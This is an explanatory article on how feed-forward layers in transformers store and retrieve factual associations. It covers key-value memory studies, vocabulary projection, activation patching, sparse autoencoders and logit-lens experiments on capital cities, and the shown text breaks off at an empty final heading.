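# How feed-forward layers store and retrieve factual associations in transformers

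## Facts, tokens and the layers of a transformer

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Almost all large ones are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of similar layers. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", such a model will usually continue with "Seattle". It has only the prompt and its weights, the numbers set during training, so the weights must somehow link the Space Needle to Seattle. Since about 2020, some researchers have looked for this link in the feed-forward layers, also known as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and have described these layers as a kind of memory. Testing that claim requires a definition of a fact and an account of how the model gets from the prompt to the answer.

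### A fact as a triple

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write a factual association as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A prompt puts the subject and relation into words and stops just before the object, and the experimenter looks at the probability the model gives to each possible continuation. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after a prompt for this triple.

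A single correct completion is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact. The model might have memorised one sentence word for word, or might print "Seattle" after anything that mentions a landmark and a city. Researchers therefore vary the prompt. CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset for testing edits, includes paraphrases of the relation ("is situated in" for "is located in") and neighbouring subjects that share the same object, as Marseille and Paris share France. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses a prompt that puts the relation before the subject, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Triples leave out much of what people would call knowledge. Hase and colleagues describe them as a basic form of knowledge and warn that other forms may behave differently.

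### Tokens and names

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, while names are often split. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) give the example of "Eiffel tower", which becomes "Eif", "fel" and "tower". They also counted the tokens in each name in the test set of CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of sentences with labelled names. With the tokenizer of the Pythia models, 87% of the names took two or more tokens, the median was three, and a few took eight to twelve. Each model family splits text differently, so these figures do not carry over exactly to other models.

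A model produces one token per run. If the answer is a name split into several tokens, the model has to append the first token to the text and run again to produce the next. Most studies of recall stop after the first token.

A model must read a subject's full name before it can add facts about that subject. As *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) points out, a model that has read only "Space" cannot yet add anything about Seattle, because the text might continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station". "Space Needle" splits into "Space", "Need" and "le", so the place to look for knowledge about the tower is "le", the last subject token.

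### One prompt through the model

The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" has nine tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, by looking up a row in a table. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector has 768 numbers. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

From here on there are nine running vectors, one per position, and each passes through the model's layers (twelve in the smallest GPT-2). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe this running vector as the residual stream. A layer never replaces it. It computes an attention output and a feed-forward output and adds both:

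h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the residual stream at position i after layer l, a(i, l) is what attention adds, and m(i, l) is what the feed-forward layer adds. In GPT-2, attention comes first and the feed-forward layer works on the result, while some other models compute the two in parallel. Most models also rescale the vector before each step. Published formulas often omit this rescaling and the constant bias terms.

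Attention moves information between positions. At position i, each of several attention heads computes a weight for position i and every earlier position. The head then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix specific to that head and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. Heads cannot use later positions, so information from "Space" and "Need" can reach the vector at "le", but not the reverse.

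The feed-forward layer applies the same function separately at each of the nine positions, and its only input at each position is the vector there. It can use the full name "Space Needle" at the token "le" only if attention has already brought information from the name's earlier tokens to that position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, "of", by its output matrix, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the model answers correctly, "Seattle" has the highest probability. The model also makes a prediction at each of the other eight positions, but only the one at "of" answers the question.

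### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

In its original form a feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put the share of these layers at two-thirds of a transformer's parameters: 8d² per layer against 4d² for attention, where d is the length of the residual vector. Written out neuron by neuron, the layer computes

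FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The input x is the residual vector at one position. The sum runs over the layer's neurons, of which the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 in each layer. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which is one row of the first matrix, and a value vector vᵢ, which comes from the second matrix. Both have the same number of entries as x. The dot product x · kᵢ is large when x points in the direction of the key. The function f turns this dot product into the neuron's activation. ReLU, for example, changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones as they are. The neuron then multiplies its value vector by the activation and adds the result to the output. These keys and values are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.

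Take an invented layer with three neurons, vectors of length three, ReLU as f, and the input x = (2, 1, 0).

| Neuron | Key k | x · k | Activation | Value v | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 2) |
| 2 | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 3) |
| 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | 0 | (5, 5, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |

The contributions of the active neurons, 1 and 2, add up to (1, 2, 5). Neuron 3 has a large value vector, but its activation is zero, so it adds nothing. The residual stream after the layer is (2, 1, 0) + (1, 2, 5) = (3, 3, 5). Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call one neuron's contribution, such as (1, 0, 3), a sub-update. Real layers add up far more sub-updates. In the 16-layer model of the 2020 study, a typical input activated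 between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer.

### The gated version

Most current models use a different feed-forward layer, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, adapted from an earlier idea called the gated linear unit. It has three matrices, so each neuron has two vectors on its input side:

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · gᵢ) (x · uᵢ) vᵢ

The gate vector gᵢ replaces the key inside f. The activation is the output of f multiplied by the dot product from a second input vector, uᵢ. The three matrices are usually called the gate, up and down projections. The layer is called SwiGLU when f is Swish (z times the sigmoid of z) and GeGLU when f is the similar function GELU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi models as using SwiGLU, and Gemma as using GeGLU.

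Shazeer offset the extra matrix by cutting the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048, which kept the parameter count the same. SwiGLU still gave slightly better predictions than ReLU, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 against 1.677. He had no explanation for the improvement.

The gate makes neurons harder to interpret, because no single key vector determines how strongly a neuron fires and the activation can be strongly negative. Suppose neuron 2 in the example keeps its old key as its gate and gets the second input vector u = (0, −1, 0). Then x · u is −1, the activation is 1 × −1 = −1, and the neuron subtracts (1, 0, 3) instead of adding it as before. As Gerstner and Schütze stress, the same value vector can therefore push the stream in opposite directions on different inputs. The output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, one per neuron, so it can still be split into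 sub-updates.

### Reading a vector and replacing one

Vocabulary projection multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token. The model does this only at the end, but the projection works on any vector of the right length, including the residual stream at a middle layer or a single value vector. In the invented example, the output vector for "Paris" is (0, 1, 0) and that for "Seattle" is (0, 0, 1). Before the feed-forward layer, the stream scores 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "Seattle". Neuron 1 adds 2 to both scores and neuron 2 adds 3 to "Seattle" alone, so the stream then scores 3 for "Paris" and 5 for "Seattle". The contributions can be added this way because the projection is linear.

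The scores may not be meaningful at early layers, because the method assumes that every layer's output uses the same coordinates as the last layer's. Geva and colleagues themselves called this assumption naive in 2020 and suggested that it may fail in the lower layers.

Unlike projection, which only reads a model's internal vectors, activation patching overwrites some of them with vectors saved from a run on a different input, so that researchers can observe the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026, *PatchLens*), the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they take the layer 20 vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer, the model answers "Paris" instead. However, *Towards Best Practices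 of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of corrupting the input and measuring the output can lead to different conclusions about which parts of a model matter.

### Storage, retrieval and readability

The question of where a model keeps a fact has at least three meanings. Storage concerns which weights, fixed across all prompts, would have to be different for the model to lack the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Retrieval happens during a particular run, at some layers and positions, when the computation turns a representation of the tower into one from which the model can produce the city. Readability concerns whether someone with a decoding tool can get "Seattle" from a given hidden state. The literature often shifts between these meanings without distinguishing them.

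Meng and colleagues used patching to study recall and changes to the weights to study storage, and expected the results to agree. Hase and colleagues later argued that tracing a fact through hidden states and finding the best place to edit it are separate questions. Hochman and colleagues note that "retrieval" could mean a gradual build-up over many layers or the arrival at one state that contains enough information to give the answer. A layer that proves necessary may be extracting the fact, preparing the vector for extraction, or changing the form of a fact that an earlier layer has already extracted.

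The clearest evidence that storing a fact is distinct from making it readable comes from Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times, so every pass has access to the same stored facts. They trained small looped models on invented biographies and measured readability after each pass as the amount of information a decoder could recover about an attribute such as a person's birth city. A city drawn at random from 200 carries 7.64 bits, from which they subtracted the decoder's remaining prediction error. In the models with eight passes, readability reached 95% of its final level a little before the halfway point when the training data covered 20,000 people, but only after about 84% of the passes when it covered 100,000. The final levels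 were almost identical. When they trained the models to answer after every pass, with a separate readout for each, the facts were nearly fully readable after the first pass.

A hidden state may contain a fact that vocabulary projection fails to show, because what can be read from the state also depends on the decoder. Massoli and colleagues got higher scores at intermediate depths from a small trained decoder than from the model's own output matrix, on the same hidden states. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) similarly compares what a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) can find in a state with what the output matrix decodes from it. It also swaps in output matrices from other stages of training while keeping the state fixed.

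The model also doesn't necessarily use a fact that is readable. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. They also caution that information the model relies on may never rank first. For example, the projection of the vector that turned "Rome" into "Paris" ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third.

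## What feed-forward keys respond to and what their values promote

We can write any feed-forward layer, even one with random weights, as a sum over neurons that each have a key and a value. Calling the layer a memory adds a claim about what training stores in those keys and values. In 2020, Geva and colleagues put that claim in a testable form by conjecturing that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and that the matching value holds a prediction of the tokens that tend to follow it.

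A feed-forward layer resembles an older kind of network, the neural memory. A neural memory takes the dot product of its input with every key, applies softmax, and uses the results as weights to average the values. A feed-forward layer differs only in using a function such as ReLU instead of softmax. Its activations don't have to sum to one, so many neurons can fire strongly at once.

### Twenty-five prefixes for each key

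The 2020 experiment used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Geva and colleagues randomly chose ten keys from each layer, 160 of the model's 65,536 in all. For each key, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text ("I love dogs" gives "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and classified each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

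The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. A key in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 on military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 on text about television shows, even though the prefixes had no wording in common. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common from about layer 10. A separate measurement on 1,600 keys, without annotators, was consistent with this. Deleting the last token of a prefix changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

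Some of these numbers are less favourable than they look. A key with 3.6 patterns responds to more than one thing. Nearly all the prefixes for one key in layer 5 end in "press", but the word is a verb in "The player is able to press" and a noun in "The company receives bad press". Three matches in 25 is also a lenient threshold. Geva and colleagues argue that so many would be unlikely among randomly drawn sentences, but the 25 prefixes all have vectors with a large component in the direction of the key, and texts with similar vectors tend to be alike anyway. The experiment did not include keys with random entries, which would have shown how much of the result comes from this similarity.

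### What the values predict

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by projecting it to the vocabulary and applying softmax. Scaling a value by a positive activation changes the resulting probabilities but not their order. For each neuron, they then took the prefix that most activated its key and checked whether the next token in the training text matched the value's top token.

In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly, up to 3.5%, or about 140 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. A token picked at random from this model's vocabulary of 267,744 would agree in 0.0004% of cases, so the observed rate is thousands of times higher than chance.

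Chance is also a weak baseline here, because some tokens are much more common than others. "The" makes up several percent of ordinary English text, so a layer whose values all had "the" as their top token might do about as well. The published examples suggest that token frequency is not the full explanation. Geva and colleagues selected the 100 values with the most confident predictions, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes continued with the predicted token. One value in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and 92% of its key's top prefixes continue that way, including "owing in large". For a value in layer 12 that predicts "jail", the share is 4%.

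The near-zero agreement in the lower layers may mean that the values there predict nothing about the next token, or only that projection is less reliable in those layers.

### From single neurons to a layer's output

A prediction stored in one neuron is only a small part of what the layer adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues took 4,000 prefixes from text the model had not trained on and compared the top token of each layer's whole output with the top token of every value vector in that layer. At every layer, the output's top token matched none of the value vectors' top tokens for at least about 68% of prefixes.

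A layer's top token can differ from the top token of every neuron in it because the layer sums their contributions. One neuron might promote American cities and another words connected with Washington State, so "Seattle" could come first in the sum without coming first for either neuron. When at least one value did share the layer's top token, that token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and in 43% of cases the input had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may have "cached" very common continuations in individual neurons.

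A layer's output also blends with the residual stream. For roughly a third of the inputs, the stream's top token in the bottom few layers was already the model's final answer, and the share grew quickly from layer 10. Feed-forward layers usually left the top token unchanged. When they changed it, the new one was usually a third token, a compromise between the stream's distribution and the layer's, and rarely the layer's own top token.

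### How a sub-update changes the probabilities

In 2022 Geva and colleagues worked out what one neuron's contribution does to the model's prediction. Write e_w for the output vector of token w, and x for the residual stream before the feed-forward layer. Projecting x to the vocabulary and applying softmax gives

p(w | x) = exp(e_w · x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(e_u · x) over all tokens u in the vocabulary. The numerator is the token's unnormalised probability. Now let neuron i add its sub-update mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ is the activation. The dot product is linear, so the new numerator is

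exp(e_w · (x + mᵢvᵢ)) = exp(e_w · x) × exp(e_w · mᵢvᵢ)

The sub-update therefore multiplies each token's unnormalised probability by exp(e_w · mᵢvᵢ). In the exponent, the dot product e_w · vᵢ depends only on the weights, so it ranks the vocabulary in the same order for every input. The activation mᵢ depends on the input and sets how strongly the neuron applies that ranking. A negative activation, which GELU and gated layers allow, reverses the ranking. When several neurons fire, their factors multiply.

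In the invented example with three neurons, the scores in the stream before the layer are 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "Seattle". If these were the only two tokens, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. Neuron 2 adds 0 to the score of "Paris" and 3 to that of "Seattle", which multiplies their unnormalised values by exp(0) = 1 and exp(3) ≈ 20. The value for "Paris" stays at 2.7, while that for "Seattle" rises from 1 to 20.1. Dividing by the new total raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.88 and lowers that of "Paris" to 0.12, even though the neuron didn't change the score of "Paris".

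Geva and colleagues write that a positive score raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it. This is true of the unnormalised probability. Because the normalising constant Z also changes, the probability itself rises only if the token's factor is larger than the average factor over the vocabulary, weighted by previous probability. The derivation also leaves out the rescaling in models like GPT-2. To check the effect of this omission, Geva and colleagues projected the value vectors with and without normalisation and found that the top 30 tokens overlapped by 64.5% on average.

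### Concepts among the top tokens

The 2022 annotation used a sample of ten value vectors per layer, 160 from the 16-layer Wikipedia model and 120 from the smallest GPT-2. Annotators saw the 30 top-scoring tokens for each vector, with no surrounding text, and looked for patterns that covered at least four of them. The patterns could be semantic (mammals) or syntactic (past-tense verbs), with a third class for names in the Wikipedia model because its vocabulary contains so many. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers" near the top, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom".

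The table shows how many of the top tokens fitted a pattern. For comparison, Geva and colleagues had annotators label whole feed-forward outputs and ten random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

| What they projected | GPT-2 | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole layer outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Whole layer outputs, counting stopwords and punctuation | 46% | 39.4% |

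The random vectors did surprisingly well, with a little over 40% of the real vectors' share in both models. People can find a pattern in almost any list of 30 words if four matches are enough. In the Wikipedia model, though, the annotators found no semantic or syntactic patterns for the random vectors, only names. In GPT-2, they marked 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens as semantic, but only 4% of the random vectors'. Other patterns accounted for about 12% of tokens for both real and random vectors, so almost all of the real vectors' advantage is semantic.

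Geva and colleagues cite the low figures for whole outputs as their reason for splitting a layer into neurons. When common function words and punctuation are excluded, a layer's whole output is harder to interpret than the individual value vectors that make it up. They concede that combinations of value vectors could also produce meanings that no single vector has, but there are far too many combinations to annotate.

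They also think the figures for single vectors are too low, because the task was hard. Annotators spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector, and a pattern such as villages near rivers in Europe is easy to miss. For the Wikipedia model, the annotators had short dictionary definitions, which sometimes misled them. For example, one vector in layer 6 promotes words for positions, including "front", "rear" and "aft". "Hind" was also on the list, but the annotator left it out because the definition supplied was of a spotted fish.

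### Promotion and elimination

A token can reach the top of the distribution because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of other tokens. To test which happens, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 examples through the Wikipedia model and a 24-layer GPT-2 and looked at two kinds of event. In a saturation event, a feed-forward layer moves the model's eventual answer to first place, where it stays. In an elimination event, a layer moves the token currently ranked first further down the ranking than any other layer does. For each event, they took the ten largest sub-updates, measured by the size of the activation times the length of the value vector, and recorded the score each gave the token that rose or fell.

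In GPT-2, a token that rose to the top received a highest score of 8.5 from the ten sub-updates, a lowest of −4.9 and a mean of 1.3. For a token that fell, these figures were 4.0, −3.6 and 0.1. The falling token's scores roughly cancelled out, so it seems to have fallen because other tokens overtook it, as happened to "Paris" above. The pattern was weaker in the Wikipedia model. Rising tokens received a highest score of 1.2 and a lowest of −0.8, falling tokens received 0.5 and −0.5, and both means were close to zero. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens.

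The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The ten largest sub-updates typically make up about 5% of the total weight of a layer's sub-updates, and the small contributions of the other four thousand neurons could add up to more. The paper's breakdown by layer also shows strong negative scores for the leading token in the last few layers. The paper traces the extreme scores to a small set of neurons, under 2% of the total in both models, that promote either very rare or very common tokens.

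Later work found more suppression. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined both the top and the bottom of each neuron's vocabulary ranking in OPT, another family of language models. Many OPT neurons fire on particular tokens, and over 80% of these lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that raise a coherent group of tokens, such as years, and others that lower one, such as tokens containing an open parenthesis. It revises the 2022 claim to say that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress concepts. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers. The 2022 annotators saw only lists of top tokens, which would not reveal what a suppression neuron does.

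### Ten vectors against toxic text

Geva and colleagues tested whether value vectors have the effect their top tokens suggest by changing activations in the 24-layer GPT-2. They searched the top tokens of its value vectors for words such as "safe" and "thank" and picked ten vectors by hand, which took less than five minutes. One promotes "thank" and "thanks", and another promotes "peaceful", "stable" and "healthy". They then fixed the activations of the ten corresponding neurons at 3 for every input and let the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text.

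An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, rated 58.5% of the unmodified model's continuations as toxic and 30.8% of the modified model's, a relative drop of 47%. Banning a list of words lowered the rate only to 46.9%. Self-debiasing, an existing method that lowers the probability of words the model itself associates with toxic text, lowered it to 37.2%. The intervention also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 21.7 to 25.3, compared with 23.9 for self-debiasing.

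The researchers also tested ten other vectors, sampled at random from those whose top tokens the classifier rated as harmless. Fixing their activations at 3 lowered toxicity only to 52.7%. Most of the effect therefore depended on which vectors the researchers chose, and they chose them by reading the top tokens. This is good evidence that projection captures something real about what a value vector does in the later layers, where all ten chosen vectors were. But neurons are not normally held at 3 on every input, so the experiment does not show when these neurons fire in normal use, or whether the model relies on them to avoid toxic output.

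### Single neurons and learned features

The annotation studies used small, old models. Since then, many researchers have stopped analyzing single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, and use sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, has a single meaning. A transcoder is similar but learns to imitate a feed-forward layer, computing the layer's output from its input with only a few active features.

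Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what this extra training gains. They treated each neuron as a feature, left its activation and value vector unchanged, and ran the neurons through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. In one test, a language model describes a feature from example texts, and the score measures how well the description predicts which new texts activate the feature. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, autoencoder features scored 0.782 and neurons 0.710. Keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token raised the neurons' score to 0.772. The autoencoder had a clearer lead on a test of separating correlated concepts, though Ye and colleagues found that score unstable. The neurons did better on a test of whether one simple concept is split across several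 features.

A randomly initialised model scored 0.679 on the description test, so much of what the test measures is present before any training, as with the random vectors in 2022.

One author also inspected 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from that layer, with the ten strongest texts for each, without knowing which were which. "Nearly as interpretable" here means that most of either kind had no clear pattern that the reader could find, including 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. The number was 23 for transcoder features. In 2020, annotators found a pattern for every key. The difference is probably due largely to the looser standard then, which required a pattern in only three of 25 texts, though the models also differ.

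*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a larger gap in interpretability between neurons and learned features. It compares 100 random autoencoder features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random feed-forward neurons and finds the features significantly more interpretable. The neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

Part of the disagreement may come from which texts the evaluator sees. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used an automated test of how easily texts that activate one unit can be told apart from texts that activate another. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the very top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range. This matters for the 2020 study, where the annotators saw 25 prefixes out of more than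 100 million tokens of text. Their labels describe the inputs that activate a key most strongly, but the key also fires at moderate strength on many other inputs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also give a reason to take neurons seriously as units. Features that closely copy a single neuron accounted for over half of all transcoder activations in late layers. When they retrained transcoders from different random starting points, most of the features that reappeared were these near-copies. Ye and colleagues had found near-copies for only 5.7% of neurons, but they studied a middle layer, used a stricter threshold, and did not weight features by how often they fire.

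### From patterns to facts

If one neuron stored the location of the Space Needle, its key would have to fire at "le" after "Space" and "Need", and hardly anywhere else, and its value would have to promote "Seattle". None of the example keys in the 2020 study is that specific. A key for television shows cannot supply the year a particular show began, and a value that completes "in large" with "part" holds knowledge of English rather than a fact about the world. The annotators looked for phrases, topics and word classes, and nobody tested whether keys respond to a subject paired with a relation. But the study sampled only ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer, so it could easily have missed neurons tied to single facts. Researchers who edit facts in models have looked for such neurons directly.

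Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a test close to the case of a two-word name. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they found the neuron and the transcoder feature whose activations best separated text with the phrase from text without it. They then checked whether the text that activated each unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did 75.6% of the time for transcoder features but almost never for neurons, even though the neurons had separated the texts nearly perfectly. A neuron can thus carry information about a phrase while responding more strongly to something else. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks per layer and therefore far more neurons, the share for neurons was 20.1%.

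A text pattern is also an indirect description of a key, because the annotators read text while the key receives a vector that attention and the earlier layers have already processed. *MemoryLLM* (2026) criticises the key-value studies for this, and for having to search large amounts of text afterwards to guess what a key responds to. The layer 16 key that fires on television shows comes after fifteen layers that could already have identified the topic. It may only be detecting their result, in which case its weights hold little of the knowledge that its label suggests.

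Several neurons together might hold a fact even if single neurons are too general to do so. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reports that models represent more specific concepts by adding up groups of neurons, and that the same neuron can belong to many groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer. From the 257 neurons that contributed most, they selected 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the two neurons in the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state instead.

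The descriptions of the individual neurons are much broader than the facts. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three that push the answer towards "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'". Another neuron, in layer 23, is described as relating to state capitals in general. For most of 50 similar questions, changing that neuron's activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

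## The logit lens and the capital of Poland

Arora and colleagues' experiment on state capitals suggests that a model works out the state first and then its capital. Researchers can look for this intermediate step by using the logit lens to read the residual stream after every layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace the method to a writer known as nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that the readings from GPT-2 move fairly steadily towards the model's final answer.

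### Reading the stream after every layer

Suppose the prompt is "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and we want to know what the model would predict after layer 10. The logit lens takes the vector at the last position after that layer and skips the remaining layers. It applies the model's final normalisation and projects the result to the vocabulary, and we read off the top few tokens. Repeating this after every layer gives a list of intermediate predictions from a single run.

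Write h for the stream after the chosen layer, F₁ to Fₙ for what the remaining layers add, and W for the output matrix. Then

model output = Norm(h + F₁ + … + Fₙ) W

logit lens = Norm(h) W

The lens therefore shows what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing.

Applying the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward layer shows how that layer changes the prediction. The example below uses invented numbers and a vocabulary of only three tokens.

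| Token | Score before | Update | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 5 | −1 | 4 | 84% | 5% |
| Warsaw | 3 | +4 | 7 | 11% | 94% |
| Berlin | 2 | +1 | 3 | 4% | 2% |

The update changes the lens's output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". "Berlin" loses probability because another token's score rises by more, as happened with "Paris" in the earlier example. This example leaves out the normalisation, which divides the stream by a measure of its size. In a real model, a large update therefore also shrinks the contribution of everything already in the stream.

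### From the country to its capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found this kind of switch in real models. They asked six models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion), for the capitals of 248 countries and territories. They put one solved example before each question so that the model would answer with just the city.

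In the 24-layer GPT-2, the readings at the last position are nonsense for the first half of the layers. In one run on the question about Poland, the top token was "Poland" after layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end, counting layers from zero. The last position is the colon after "A", so attention must have brought the country there from earlier in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues also read the stream between attention and the feed-forward layer in layer 19. The top token was still "Poland" at that point, so the feed-forward layer changed it to "Warsaw".

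The pattern also appears in averages over the questions a model answered correctly. In most of the models, the country climbs the ranking first and the city then overtakes it, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Two other tasks gave similar curves. In one, the model had to put 1,567 verbs into the past tense ("Today I abolish. Yesterday I"). In the other, it had to name an object's colour with a capital letter, as in the solved example.

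### Moving the update to another country

If layer 19 adds something that means "capital of", the same vector should also work for other countries. To test this in the 24-layer GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that the feed-forward layer added in a single run. They then gave the model prompts that had nothing to do with capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue the pattern with "China". They replaced the output of every feed-forward layer from 18 to 23 with the saved vector and checked whether the model produced "Beijing" instead. They did the same with vectors from the other two tasks.

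| Task | Right answer became the top token | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capital letters | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The success rates are modest, but in many cases the vector raised the rank of the right word without bringing it to the top. The typical rank of the right capital improved from about 10th to 3rd, and for US state capitals from about 17th to 4th. In one recorded error, the output for Armenia was Vienna, the capital of a different country.

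These figures compare the altered model with the normal one, so they combine the effects of adding the vector and removing six layers' own outputs. Merullo and colleagues separated the two effects for capital letters. Accuracy on the colour task was 4.5% without the feed-forward layers in the top third of the model, and 29.5% with the saved vector in their place. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it gave 0%, and the intact model scored 41%. The results for other models are weaker. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the method worked well for capital letters but had only a slight effect on capital cities.

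Like a value vector with a fixed activation, the saved vector changes the score of "Beijing" by the same amount, apart from normalisation, whether the stream represents China or Poland. It can therefore raise the scores of capitals as a group, but it cannot match each capital to its country. Suppose the stream gives "China" a score of 8, "Beijing" 4 and "Warsaw" 1, and the vector adds 6 to every capital. "Beijing" then has the highest score, 10, but it beats "Warsaw" only because it was already ahead.

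So where the transplant succeeds, the link between China and Beijing must come from elsewhere, such as the way the model's vectors for countries and cities are arranged, or the attention layers, which were still running. The feed-forward update there helps retrieve the fact but does not store it. However, the experiment does not rule out that layer 19 also adds something specific to Warsaw when the question is about Poland.

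Older word-vector models, which give every word one fixed vector, have a similar regularity. Subtracting the vector for "Poland" from the vector for "Warsaw" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "China" from "Beijing". *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* suggests that Merullo and colleagues' update may be the same vector as the difference between "Athens" and "Greece", when that difference is computed in a part of the vector space that encodes word meaning.

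That regularity is known to fail for relations that are not one-to-one, and the switch from subject to answer fails for them too. Merullo and colleagues tried three such relations: a person's nationality, a country's official language, and the kind of animal something is. The subject did not rise to the top of the ranking before the answer in any of them. The model still answered 73.2% of the nationality questions and 71.2% of the language questions correctly, so it must have another way to recall these facts. Noun plurals mostly did not show the pattern either, although they are one-to-one. The location of the Space Needle is a many-to-one fact, because Seattle has many landmarks, so a model may not find Seattle the way it finds Warsaw.

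### Answers that are already in the prompt

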